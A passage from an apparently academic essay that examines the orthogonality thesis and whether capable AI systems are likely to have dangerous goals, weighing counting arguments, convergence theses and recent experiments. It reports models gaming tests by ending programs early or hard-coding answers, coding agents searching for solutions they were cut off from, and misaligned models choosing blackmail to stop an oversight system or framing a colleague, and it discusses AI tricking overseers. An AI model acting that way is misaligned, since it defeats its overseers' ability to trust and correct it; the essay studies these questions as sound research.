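These claims are about how minds work, not what words mean. The first is plausible, since a machine that thought only about chess could not outwit governments. Häggström and Dung more or less grant the second. Nearly all the disagreement is about the third.

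Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, finds that a similar substitution has a similar effect. He examines the argument that intelligent machines will design still more intelligent ones, leading to an explosion of intelligence. Because some people doubt that intelligence is a single thing, he restates the argument in terms of two capacities. Systems with more of the first capacity, which might be programming ability, are better at creating systems with still more of it. The second is any capacity we care about, such as doing science or taking over the world. The restated argument works if large enough increases in the first capacity bring increases in the second. Chalmers calls it a substantive question which capacities are related in this way, and he finds the relation more plausible for doing science than for being happy.

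The corresponding question for the catastrophe argument is which capabilities come with which goals. Dung says a critic would have to show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities. He thinks current methods are evidence against this. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise a reward that its designers specify, and designers can train systems to do well on almost any reward. Some video-game systems have found ways to collect reward by going round in circles for ever instead of playing the game as intended, which shows that a system can pursue a meaningless objective very competently. Dung leaves open whether a wide variety of rewards could also produce the ability to solve many complex real-world tasks, and whether his reasoning applies to systems trained in other ways.

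The Arbital article cites theoretical designs for agents that can reflect on themselves, keep their preferences stable, and have any utility function. As of early 2017, the computing time these designs needed was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they reasoned about, so it grew roughly as 2 to the power of 2^n. That is 256 at n = 3 and about 18 billion billion at n = 6. No one could build such a machine. But the article argues that anyone who expects all AIs to end up valuing sapient life must believe that engineers could make such designs practical for that goal but not for making paperclips. This is a fair challenge to someone who holds that view, though designs this impractical are weak evidence about real machines.

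Heylighen does argue that capability might depend on goals, because a mind without values to guide its attention would face the frame problem. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would have to consider everything that might get in its way, including hurricanes, termites and software bugs. It would also have to consider how its countermeasures interact, since replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but the metal can rust. Living things cope because they have many partly conflicting values, each triggered by different circumstances.

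No agent needs a complete list of obstacles. Human conquerors did not have one, and neither would a benevolent AI trying to end poverty. If Heylighen is right that flexible intelligence requires many values, the paperclip maximiser is a poor example of a dangerous AI. But the conquerors also had many values, including love for their families and horses, so having many values does not guarantee that an agent is safe.

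### How often reflection has to fail

Reflection refutes the some-goal premise only if every possible agent capable of overpowering humanity would reconsider its final goals and replace any dangerous ones with safe ones before it caused a catastrophe. Müller and Cannon's evidence is that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. This is true, but humans also sometimes fail to do so, and the premise holds if even one sufficiently capable agent could fail.

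Armstrong lists scientists and mathematicians whose ethics ranged from humanitarian to vindictive. The few who did real evil include Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who killed people with homemade bombs, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's lethal experiments on prisoners during the Second World War. Both had general intelligence by any definition, and both could reflect on their goals. These examples show that being able to reflect is not enough to make an agent safe. They do not show what a superintelligence would do, since greater intelligence might have changed their minds.

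Reflection could also lead an agent towards a dangerous goal. Müller and Cannon themselves say that there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligent being might come to accept this view. They do not endorse it, and add that acting on it might not involve harming anyone. Still, it is hard to rely on reflection for safety while allowing that it might lead an agent to favour human extinction.

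Their objection is more damaging to the any-goal premise than to the some-goal premise. If thinking carefully about goals tends to make an agent abandon pointless ones, then a highly capable agent might be unable to go on counting grains of sand, or to keep most of the other strange goals that the any-goal premise covers. Someone who relies on that premise has to explain why nearly all of these goals would survive, while the some-goal premise requires only one dangerous goal that could survive long enough.

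How often reflection fails matters again once the conclusion is about probability. Suppose a capable system starts with a dangerous goal and becomes safe only if four steps succeed: it reconsiders the goal, it revises it, the new goal is safe, and all this happens before it does harm. If each step has a 90% chance of succeeding if the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance that the system becomes safe in time is 0.9^4, or about 66%, which leaves about a 34% chance that it does not. If each step had a 99% chance, the remainder would be about 4%.

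## Adding a premise that makes dangerous goals likely

Whether a system would give up a dangerous goal after reflecting on it matters only if capable systems start out with dangerous goals. The likelihood premise is that the systems people actually build have a substantial chance of starting out with such goals. Every conclusion stronger than "a catastrophe is possible" requires this premise.

### A claim about how people build AI

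The likelihood premise differs from a strong form of orthogonality, on which intelligence and goals are statistically unrelated. A lack of correlation wouldn't establish that dangerous goals are likely, because capability and goals would be unrelated whether 5% or 95% of systems at every level of capability had dangerous goals. A strong correlation wouldn't be reassuring by itself either, because the most capable systems might be the most likely to have dangerous goals.

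Dung sees a closer connection between the orthogonality thesis and how likely good goals are. He writes that if a superintelligence were very likely, though not certain, to have good goals, this would be compatible with the thesis as stated but might conflict with its spirit. This is a fair remark about what people hope to get from the thesis, but how likely good goals are depends on what developers try to build and how well their methods work. Someone might give a system a dangerous goal on purpose. Developers might also reward the wrong thing by mistake, or reward the right thing and get a system that has learned to pursue something else.

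Yudkowsky and Soares hold a strong version of the likelihood premise. According to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical reply to their book, their central thesis is that training methods like today's would produce AIs with preferences very different from human ones, and that such AIs, once more powerful than people, would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Because this thesis is about training methods, it could be false even if Bostrom's orthogonality thesis were true. The critics object that the book supports it with an analogy to natural selection rather than evidence about AI.

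### The counting argument

The best-known attempt to get from possible goals to probable ones is the counting argument:

1. The great majority of possible final goals would be dangerous in a sufficiently capable agent.
2. An advanced AI will have some goal from this huge range, and we have no strong reason to expect one of the few safe ones.
3. So an advanced AI will probably have a dangerous goal.

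Instrumental convergence supports the first step. The second step relies on the hidden assumption that the AI's goal is selected at random, with every goal equally likely. Philosophers call this the principle of indifference, which assigns all outcomes the same probability when there is no reason to favour some of them.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to explain the trouble with this principle. In the paradox, an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and someone draws a straight line across the circle at random. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how the line is chosen. It is 1/3 if one picks the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the line's midpoint at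 random from the whole disc. Each method treats all its options equally, so "a random line" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to draw it, and the same is true of "a random goal".

The chance of getting a dangerous goal depends heavily on how goals are selected. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 possible goals are dangerous, but training tends to produce goals from a region containing just 100 of them, of which only 5 are dangerous.

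| How a system gets its goal | Chance that the goal is dangerous |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 goals are equally likely | 99% |
| Only the 100 goals in the region are possible, all equally likely | 5% |
| Only the region is possible, but each dangerous goal is ten times as likely as each safe one | About 34% |
| Training hits the region nine times in ten and otherwise lands anywhere outside it | About 14% |

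In every row, 99% of possible goals are dangerous, so the first step of the counting argument is true. The rows differ only in how training works. The third and fourth rows show that a mostly safe region is not enough for safety, since training might favour the dangerous goals in it or produce goals outside it.

If every goal remained possible, getting from 99% to 5% would require training to make each safe goal, on average, 1,881 times as likely as each dangerous one. Training routinely achieves far more extreme selection than this.

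### Belrose and Pope's parody

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope make that point in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), an essay for the blog AI Optimists. They criticize an argument from Carlsmith's report on scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power. The argument is that schemers can have a very wide range of goals and still do well in training, whereas an AI that does well without scheming needs fairly specific goals. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, so we should expect training to produce one.

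Belrose and Pope reply with a parody, which concludes that we should expect training to produce neural networks that only memorise their training examples. A network that memorises can do anything with new examples, whereas one that has learned the underlying pattern must treat them in a specific way, so there are "more" networks that memorise. Belrose and Pope apply this argument to a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to each pair has about 430 million digits. The network was trained on only 992 pairs. Nearly all the ways of getting those 992 right get most of the others wrong, yet the trained network did well on new pairs.

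Bad networks do exist, so their absence can't explain this. In another experiment that Belrose and Pope describe, researchers deliberately trained networks to do badly on new examples. The networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50%. An ordinarily trained network scored 98.5%, although bad networks lay close by in the space of possible settings. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting is no guide to what training produces, and they put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

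The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* counts the wrong things, which he called a subtle but basic mathematical mistake. Training chooses among settings of a network, and many settings can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a network has 20 bits of memory. A simple rule that fits the data takes up 6 bits, and the other 14 can be anything, so 2^14 = 16,384 settings contain the rule. A table of memorised answers takes up 16 bits, so only 2^4 = 16 settings contain it. If training picked at random from all of these, it would find the rule 99.9% of the time. Counting settings therefore gives us reason to expect that networks will learn patterns, as they do.

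This answers the parody, but it also means that the conclusion depends entirely on what one counts. A defender of the likelihood premise would have to show that most of the settings training can reach give the system dangerous goals. One commenter on the essay argued that a bias towards simplicity would favour an arbitrary goal, because "the goal is" followed by whatever happens to be in memory is a simpler specification than "the goal is helpfulness". The commenter added that, to survive training, a clever enough system with an arbitrary long-term goal would still give the right answers.

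That reasoning assumes that a network stores its goal separately from the machinery that pursues it. Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce this separation. Machinery that can serve any goal has to hold a lot of knowledge that is useless for its current one, and developers usually get better results by training a whole network for its task. In their view, a system first learns patterns of behaviour, and "goal" is a name people give to some of those patterns. The commenter's reasoning also assumes a system that can already plan and deceive, and he accepts that counting provides negligible evidence if scheming is ruled out for other reasons.

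Carlsmith prefers a looser version of the argument, which he admits is "not especially principled". Suppose we know only that Bob ate out on Saturday in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. It seems sensible to assign a substantial probability to his having eaten Chinese food. If we then learn that Bob went golfing last week, although the city has far more cinemas than golf courses, we learn that he likes golf but not much about his taste in food. Similarly, Carlsmith thinks we can't infer whether training favours good goals from the discovery that it favours networks that learn patterns. But he grants that real evidence about what training favours could quickly outweigh any argument from counting.

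The counting argument seems to give a reason not to assume that goals will be safe, and someone who knew nothing about training might reasonably start from it. But people do know something about training. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* includes a similar concession in its author's comments, that counting is some evidence but carries less weight the further it is from how developers actually train AI. His example is that only a vanishingly small share of the possible animals cleverer than a mouse have legs, yet evolution readily produces legs.

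### Whether capability and good goals come together

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a similar example in the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). Most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, but nobody expects to board a plane like that. The danger depends on whether the process that produces a technology tends towards the harmless versions.

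Garfinkel accepts the orthogonality thesis, but he argues that making AI more intelligent and giving it the right goals aren't really separate projects. The metal strip in a thermostat both makes it act as if it were trying to keep the temperature steady and enables it to do so. A reinforcement learning system starts out behaving more or less at random. As training goes on, the same feedback makes it act as if it has a goal and improves its ability to achieve it. Garfinkel therefore objects to a picture that often comes with the thesis, in which AI becomes steadily more intelligent while a separate group of people try to work out how to give it the right goals, and disaster follows if they haven't finished by the time the first superintelligence arrives.

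His main example is a robot that cleans houses. Suppose its developers write a line of code that rewards it for reducing dust. In simulation, the robot throws out dusty valuables and rips open cushions to get at the dust inside. Nobody would sell this robot, and a few more lines of code wouldn't capture everything people care about in a tidy house. To build a robot worth selling, the developers need better ways of conveying what people want, such as having the system learn from human judgments of its behaviour. Alignment researchers work on these methods. The capable product therefore has to wait until developers can give it good goals, and there is no outside deadline by which alignment has to catch up.

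Garfinkel's argument, if right, weakens the support for the likelihood premise but doesn't affect the some-goal premise. On his view, developers who notice that a system is becoming a superhuman dust destroyer will stop developing it long before it gets there.

He also describes how this reassurance could fail. Cleaning is easy to judge, but a bad city plan may take decades to show its faults. Alignment methods could fall into an "unhappy valley" where they are good enough to make a system look sensible but not to make it safe. A system's goals might also match its developers' only in the conditions where they tested it. And somebody who wanted to cause destruction might keep developing a system that any normal developer would abandon.

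Recent AI development supports both sides of this. Language models became useful assistants largely because developers trained them to do what people ask, which is the kind of connection Garfinkel had in mind. But these assistants also generalize beyond their training examples. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that they can follow instructions in other languages even when those examples were in English.

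But developers now release very capable systems whose aims differ slightly but visibly from what was intended. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier coding models 20 hard problems from large software projects such as Linux. He blocked their internet access and removed all later versions of the code so that they could not look up the real solution. Nearly every model searched for it anyway, in the project's records or elsewhere on the computer. The models rarely did this on easy problems. Gui thinks they learned the shortcut in training, from exercises where the answer was available.

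This looks like a mild form of the unhappy valley. The models are useful enough to sell, and the process that made them useful did not remove a habit their users don't want. But it also matches another of Garfinkel's predictions, that people would see small failures before large ones. A model that searches for an answer key is very different from one that would harm people to get it.

### Dung's argument from reinforcement learning

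Garfinkel's robot causes trouble because it is good at removing dust. This example fits Dung's argument that training can make a system excellent at maximising almost any reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour. Dung adds that if a goal is just a pattern in a system's behaviour, then the reward function determines the system's final goal, and that goal is independent of the system's skill.

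He admits that the reward can't be too sparse. A system rewarded only for curing cancer would almost never receive a reward, so it would have little to learn from. He leaves open whether only a few rewards could produce the wide abilities of a superintelligence. If so, great ability would indirectly restrict goals. He also leaves open whether systems that learn in other ways, such as by imitating examples, have goals at all, which some philosophers deny.

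A reward function also may not determine the goal an agent learns. The discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay includes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023), who trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so going right earned the same reward as collecting the coin, and the agent learned to go right. Optimists can also cite this experiment, because moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training games was enough to fix the problem.

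Even without these limits, Dung's argument would support only a claim about what people could build. That is still valuable, because it applies the some-goal premise to methods that engineers use rather than to the space of all possible minds. But the designers choose the reward, and if nearly any reward will work, they can choose a good one. Dung himself concludes that the risk is significant if superintelligence is probable and harmless goals are very difficult to instil, and he calls both of these strong assumptions.

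*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) offers some support for the second assumption. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the designers intended. The paper adapts a set of simple test environments to language models and concludes that reward hacking is a structural consequence of training capable models on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what people want. More reinforcement learning did not correct it. If this holds outside such simple environments, developers should expect some gap between what they want and what they get. Such a gap would not be enough to establish the likelihood premise, because a goal can be slightly wrong without being dangerous, as Thorstad's green-tea example showed.

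### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Until recently, claims about the goals of capable AI rested almost entirely on thought experiments and video games. Since 2025, researchers have tested how small changes in training affect the behaviour of large language models. The main finding is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow area makes it misbehave in many others.

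Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The examples were 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained undisclosed security flaws. Nothing in the data concerned violence or power. But when asked about unrelated subjects, the model sometimes expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not. According to Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, misaligned answers made up about 20% of replies to eight questions that Betley's team had picked for their interesting results, and about 6% of replies to 48 questions fixed in advance.

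Fine-tuning on bad data other than code can also make a model misaligned. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects had a larger effect than training it on insecure code. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning the open model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

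The effect does not appear consistently in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. They had the models complete 240 sentences, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. One large model's answer changed from ending the friendship, after training on secure code, to finding the person and threatening them with a gun, after training on insecure code. But only 2 of the 12 models were consistently worse after insecure code when the researchers repeated the training with a different random starting point. Both had more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training, and across all 12 models the effect tended to be larger in larger models (a correlation of 0.67).

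That correlation counts against the expectation that more capable models will resist bad influences, though it depends heavily on a few very large models. The timing of the misalignment is more encouraging. On average, the affected models had learned 93% of the skill of writing insecure code before they became misaligned, so stopping early would have kept most of the skill and avoided the misalignment. All 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, and stopping early never prevented this while keeping at least 90% of the skill. Stopping early could therefore separate most of the skill from the broader misalignment for insecure code but not for medical advice, which suggests that Garfinkel's claim about intertwining may hold for some tasks and not others.

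In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues could partly predict a model's alignment scores after fine-tuning from its internal activity beforehand. Earlier training therefore seems to affect where later training leads, which one would not expect if each round picked a new goal at random. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can hide misalignment instead of removing it. A model may behave well on ordinary questions but badly on questions that resemble its training data, such as those that come with a coding template. This makes it harder to measure the probability of dangerous goals by asking a model questions.

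These experiments support the some-goal premise but do not settle it. They show that the ability to write code and discuss ethics fluently does not guarantee good behaviour, and that existing methods can produce a model with hostile dispositions without anyone asking for them. But the premise concerns an agent capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and nobody has shown that these models are. It also concerns final goals, and a model that talks about ruling the world in 6% of its answers and gives normal advice in the rest may not be pursuing any goal.

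The experiments support the likelihood premise more strongly, because they are evidence about methods people use. They make accidents more believable, since the harmful behaviour went far beyond the training data. But the researchers chose bad data on purpose, and the results varied with the model, the subject and the length of training. The figures of 6%, 20% and 40.7% are therefore not estimates of the chance that a future system will have a dangerous goal.

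### Misalignment from reward hacking

Developers can try to keep bad advice out of their training data, but faulty rewards are harder to rule out. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that a model that learned to exploit such rewards also became misaligned in other ways. Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this finding in *Shallow Beliefs*. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a set of 103 programming problems with incorrect tests that an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into its code, and its instructions hinted at these tricks. Jose and Stastny ran each version of the experiment five times.

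Models that learned to cheat did so almost every time by the end. As the cheating began, their scores rose on tests of misalignment unrelated to programming. In one test, a model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that would detect misaligned AI. In another, it could gain more influence by framing a colleague for breaking the law. Scores did not rise this way for models that never learned to cheat.

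When Jose and Stastny told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case, it still learned to cheat, but it scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never cheated. The reward and the behaviour it encouraged were the same with or without this instruction, so neither a count of possible goals nor a description of the reward function would have predicted the difference in wider effects. The remedy may not be dependable, since Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit from it when they repeated the original work.

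Jose and Stastny also tried to prevent the problem in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Afterwards it spoke well of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning, but what it said about its values was a poor guide to how further training would change it. When it then learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, against 0.25 to 0.36 across five.

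This is closer to the catastrophe argument than the experiments with bad advice, because the misbehaviour grew out of reinforcement learning on a flawed reward, and developers of capable systems use reinforcement learning heavily. Some of the behaviour also looks like seeking power and evading oversight. But the researchers supplied the hints, the impossible problems and the tempting scenarios. Blackmail in a test is not an attempt to disempower humanity, and a model that frames a colleague when given the opportunity may have no lasting goal that would lead it to seek such opportunities. Showing that catastrophe is likely would require evidence that such dispositions persist, become more ambitious as systems grow more capable, and survive developers' efforts to remove them. Showing that it is very unlikely would require equally good evidence that they don't.

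## Testing the argument against claims that goals converge

A convergence thesis is any claim that sufficiently intelligent agents tend towards, or must have, a restricted set of final goals. If all capable agents ended up wanting what is good for people, their initial goals would hardly matter. Convergence theses that rely on moral knowledge need separate treatment. The ones considered here rely on how agents learn, what they learn from, what disadvantages their goals bring, and which agents win when they compete.

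### What a convergence thesis has to show

To defeat the catastrophe argument, a convergence thesis has to meet four conditions:

1. The goals that agents converge on are safe for humans.
2. The convergence covers the systems people will actually build.
3. It happens before a system can do irreversible harm.
4. It is strong enough to govern what the system does.

Two examples in the Arbital article show why converging goals would weaken the catastrophe argument only if those goals were safe. One is the claim that any AI, however people build it, will end up pursuing only its own survival. The other is that an AI built to make paperclips would reject that goal as stupid and come to value all sapient life. Both contradict the orthogonality thesis, but only the second is reassuring. If the first were true, every capable system would have a reason to get rid of anyone who might switch it off.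 Even an AI that valued all sapient life might not be safe for humans if it counted trillions of digital minds as sapient and wanted the Earth's resources to run them.

A convergence thesis also fails to refute the argument if it doesn't apply to the AI systems that developers build. Suppose that agents become kind if they grow up among people, as children do, but developers train AI in some other way. The thesis would then be true but wouldn't cover their systems. It also has to cover systems built by reckless and malicious developers, because somebody who wanted a destructive system would look for a design to which the thesis didn't apply.

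The timing of convergence matters because extinction is permanent. Suppose a system can overpower humanity at a capability level of 100 but reliably adopts good goals only at 1,000. If its capability doubles every year, it takes more than three years to get from the first level to the second. If it kills everyone in the second year, adopting good goals in the fourth does not undo the catastrophe.

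Finally, an agent can have a safe goal but give it too little weight. Suppose every AI came to value human lives, but one valued each life at only a thousand paperclips. It would kill all eight billion people if doing so gained it more than eight trillion paperclips. At a gram each, those paperclips would take eight million tonnes of steel, about two days of world production.

### Necessary and probable convergence

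A convergence thesis that meets all four conditions may claim that goals must converge or only that they usually do. If they must, no agent capable enough to cause a catastrophe could have a dangerous goal. This contradicts the some-goal premise, so it defeats even the conclusion that a catastrophe is possible. If the thesis covers only agents that people could build, it refutes the premise only for those agents, but they are the ones that matter in practice.

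If convergence is probable, most agents that capable would have safe goals. The some-goal premise would still hold, since it requires only one possible exception. But the likelihood premise would be weaker, because each system would be less likely to be dangerous.

That is less reassuring the more systems there are. Suppose people build 100 capable systems and each is safe with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is dangerous is then 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. That chance falls to about 10% if each system is safe with probability 0.999, and to about 1% if each is safe with probability 0.9999.

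Real systems are not independent, because developers train them on overlapping data with similar methods and run many copies of each. Armstrong remarks in a note that a niche goal would stop being niche if somebody copied an AI with that goal millions of times. The table shows how copying changes the result when each system is safe with probability 0.99.

| How the 100 systems are related | Chance that at least one is dangerous | Number dangerous if any are |
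|---|---|---|
| All independent | About 63% | Usually one or two |
| Ten independent models, ten copies of each | About 10% | Usually ten |
| 100 copies of one model | 1% | All 100 |

In every row, the expected number of dangerous systems is one. Copying makes it less likely that any system is dangerous, but means that many more are dangerous if one is. Shared training without exact copying would probably fall somewhere in between, because a shared training flaw might make several systems dangerous without affecting all of them.

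One dangerous system among 99 safe ones may not cause a catastrophe. The others could watch it, repair the security holes it would need, deny it money and computers, and help people shut it down. Suppose each system has a 1% chance of being dangerous, and the others contain each dangerous system 95% of the time. With 100 independent systems, the chance that at least one is dangerous and escapes containment is 1 − 0.9995^100, or about 5%. With 100 copies of one model, there are no safe systems to help if the model is dangerous, so the chance of catastrophe is 1% if nothing else stops the copies. Containment would have to work 99% of the time for the independent systems to be as safe as the copies.

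In the earlier formula for the probability of catastrophe, containment lowers the chance that a dangerous system succeeds, not the chance that one exists. It works less well if attack is much easier than defence, as it might be with an engineered virus, or if the dangerous system is far ahead of the rest. The safe systems also have to be useful, because one whose goal is to do nothing won't stop another system from doing harm.

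### Armstrong's list

Armstrong argues against a strong convergence thesis, on which every superintelligence designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals, smaller than the range of goals people have now. He thinks much of the thesis's appeal comes from its wording. The claim that all rational beings would follow the same morality sounds plausible, but it sounds ridiculous when reworded to say that all superefficient algorithms would carry out the same task. He repeats an online commenter's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

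Armstrong's main argument is that goals would have to converge even when designers tried to prevent it. A designer with an immoral goal would want an AI that shared the goal and kept it, and would try every available method to build one. The convergence thesis implies that all such designers fail, even if they know about the convergence and plan for it. Armstrong adds that difficulty in giving an AI the intended goal is not evidence of convergence, because accidents and faulty code might produce a wider range of goals instead of a narrower one.

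He ends with a list of what a person who denies the orthogonality thesis must believe:

1. For some goals, an agent that can build a superintelligence can't build one that shares its own goal, even though such a superintelligence could exist.
2. Such a goal can't arise by accident either, and errors do not make the range of possible goals much wider.
3. Nobody can build an oracle or a general-purpose planner, or put a superintelligence's planning ability to a new use.
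4. A superintelligence can always trick its overseers, however careful they are.
5. People can build an algorithm that does certain things if it will keep running afterwards, but not one that does the same things if it will then be switched off.
6. An AI will always come to care about the real world for its own sake.
7. No trick that anyone could think of would constrain a superintelligence's goals.

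Several of these items come from ways to build a dangerous system from a harmless one. Somebody could connect an oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions, to a human-level AI with any goal. The AI would use the oracle to find which of its options best served that goal, so the combination would act like a superintelligence with that goal. The item about overseers comes from Armstrong's scenario in which a committee of human-level AIs checks everything a superintelligence does and approves only what serves the committee's goal.

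The item about switching off rules out a scheme in which a kind AI agrees to serve a bad goal for one day in return for something very good afterwards. Its user could switch it off that evening without keeping the promise, then start a fresh copy the next morning and make the same offer. The item about the real world rules out a similar trade, in which an AI that cares only about a game gives useful advice in exchange for favours inside the game.

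An obvious objection is that Armstrong argues against a stronger claim than his opponents need to make. He concedes that his argument works less well against incompleteness, the weaker claim that superintelligences cannot have large categories of goals. His list is even less effective against the view that convergence is merely common. All seven items could be false and nearly every superintelligence could still have good goals, if people were able to build a dangerous one but hardly ever did.

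The objection is right about probability, but only the strong opponent's view threatens the conclusion that a catastrophe is possible, so the list targets the right opponent for that conclusion. The list may be broader than the catastrophe argument needs. A critic could believe that every superintelligence is kind and still accept that criminals might trick or blackmail one into helping them. Several items on the list would then be false even though no superintelligence had a bad goal. The danger would remain, since a kind oracle attached to a vicious planner is about as dangerous as a vicious one.

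### Moral learning and general learning

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests that moral ability and general problem-solving share a root, and he bases this largely on child development. An infant has to trust the people around her before she has evidence that they are reliable, because otherwise she would never get that evidence. To predict what they will do, she has to work out what they want and believe. In their second year, children try to help a stranger finish a task without being offered a reward. By three or four, they resist rules from adults that seem harmful or unfair.

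It is unclear whether this applies to AI. An infant needs other people to care for her and has to keep up relations with them, so cooperation and learning develop together, whereas developers supply an AI system with data and computers whether or not it cooperates. Railton answers that language models learned a great deal of grammar from text without anyone programming the rules, and suggests that similar methods might find ethical structure in human interactions. That is a good reason to think AI could learn to recognise harm, but a weaker reason to think it would avoid causing it, because, as Dung points out, understanding what is right does not guarantee wanting to do it.

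Railton allows that people with "Machiavellian" personalities seem to be exceptions, since they can be quite intelligent and succeed for a long time by taking advantage of others. He replies that exploiting a community of inquirers is different from building and sustaining one, and that no known human community consists mainly of such people. This may be a good reason to want cooperative AI researchers, but an AI that wanted to overpower humanity wouldn't need to build a scientific community, since it could exploit the existing one.

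Cooperation also need not include everyone. Railton gives the example of self-driving cars, which would learn faster by sharing their data than by each using its own to gain an advantage over the others. The cars would have reason to cooperate with one another, but sharing data would not make them care about cyclists. He mentions that children come to prefer people they see as members of their own group as they become more socially sophisticated, though he adds that this does not stop people from cooperating widely with strangers. If AI systems developed a similar preference, humans might be outside the group.

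Railton himself expects that people will have to negotiate with artificial agents whose aims differ from their own, much as they do with governments and corporations. So even if moral learning is linked to general learning, the link supports only the claim that goals will probably converge, and mainly for systems trained to work with people.

### Values learned from human text

Heylighen has a more direct reason to expect AI to have human values. A language model writes by choosing plausible continuations of a text, and it learns what is plausible from human authors, who mostly condemn murder and theft. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", it will continue with something like "evil". He argues that there is zero probability that a model asked for the most productive paperclip factory will suggest using human flesh as raw material. He also argues that language models have no drive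 to survive or dominate, because developers and users select them for being useful.

Heylighen's claim gives more reason than most convergence theses to expect safe goals, since human values are at least tolerable to humans. It also meets the timing condition, because a model would absorb those values along with its knowledge instead of discovering them later. But which systems the claim covers is uncertain. Heylighen limits it to language models and similar networks, and he considers what would happen if a developer forced one to maximise a single measure instead. He agrees that this would invite nightmare scenarios, but thinks the system would be too inflexible to carry them out.

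His reason is the frame problem, which he illustrates with chess. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a game has about 4 × 10^88 sequences of moves, far too many for any computer to examine. Chess programs therefore use rules of thumb to pick out promising moves, and he thinks such rules don't transfer easily to the rest of the world. But developers can start with a model that has learned from human text what tends to be relevant, then use reinforcement learning to train it to pursue a goal over a long period. The frame problem doesn't resolve the open question of whether the model's original values would still govern its actions after enough of this training.

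The strength condition is a problem even for ordinary language models. Heylighen gives the example of a model that tries to save a user's job by looking for evidence to blackmail the user's boss. He expects guardrails to prevent such obvious wrongs, but the need for them suggests that absorbed values are not always enough to govern what a model does. Human text also contains many convincing villains, and a good predictor must be able to continue their speeches. In the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, a modest amount of insecure code was enough to make GPT-4o sometimes express a wish to take over the world. Monstrous suggestions therefore remain possible, though they may be very unlikely from a well-trained model.

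Heylighen accepts that a language model is not guaranteed to always make the moral choice, so his thesis supports probable convergence at most. Because large models learn from much the same text, their successes and failures may resemble those of the copies in the table more than those of independent systems. Heylighen also thinks people can monitor and retrain models more easily than they can other people, which is fair for systems that cannot yet resist retraining.

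### The cost of being able to pursue any goal

In *Orthogonality is expensive*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge distinguishes orthogonality in design, which means that people can construct a system for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, which means that a single system can switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. His post is about runtime orthogonality. Bostrom's thesis is about orthogonality in design, so the post is not an attack on it, although the title might suggest one.

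A system that can switch goals freely has separate parts. One part predicts the consequences of an action, another scores them, and a planner looks for the action with the best score. Replacing the scoring part gives the system a new goal and leaves the rest unchanged. But planning from scratch at every step takes a lot of computation. It is often more efficient to train a network to go directly from a situation to a good action, so that most of the computation is done in advance. Such a network is less flexible, because what it learned for one reward may be useless for another. It may not even have learned facts about the world that did not affect its reward.

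This makes it inefficient for one system to serve every goal, but we cannot infer from it which goals systems will have. A network specialised for a dangerous goal would gain the same efficiency as one specialised for a good goal. One commenter on the post therefore observed that danger requires only a very weak form of orthogonality. Another suggested that the goals easiest to serve efficiently are those that fit the training task. It would be easy to align a chatbot with friendly conversation and hard to align it with power-seeking, while the reverse might hold for an agent trained to win long games. If that is right, alignment could get harder as developers move from training chatbots to training agents that plan far ahead.

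The post somewhat challenges Armstrong's list. Armstrong finds it hard to believe that nobody could put a superintelligence's planning ability to a new use, but a network without separate parts may have no planner to take out and reuse. A thief who stole such a system, if it were friendly, could not just insert a new goal but could still retrain it. Millidge argues only that flexibility takes more resources, not that it is impossible.

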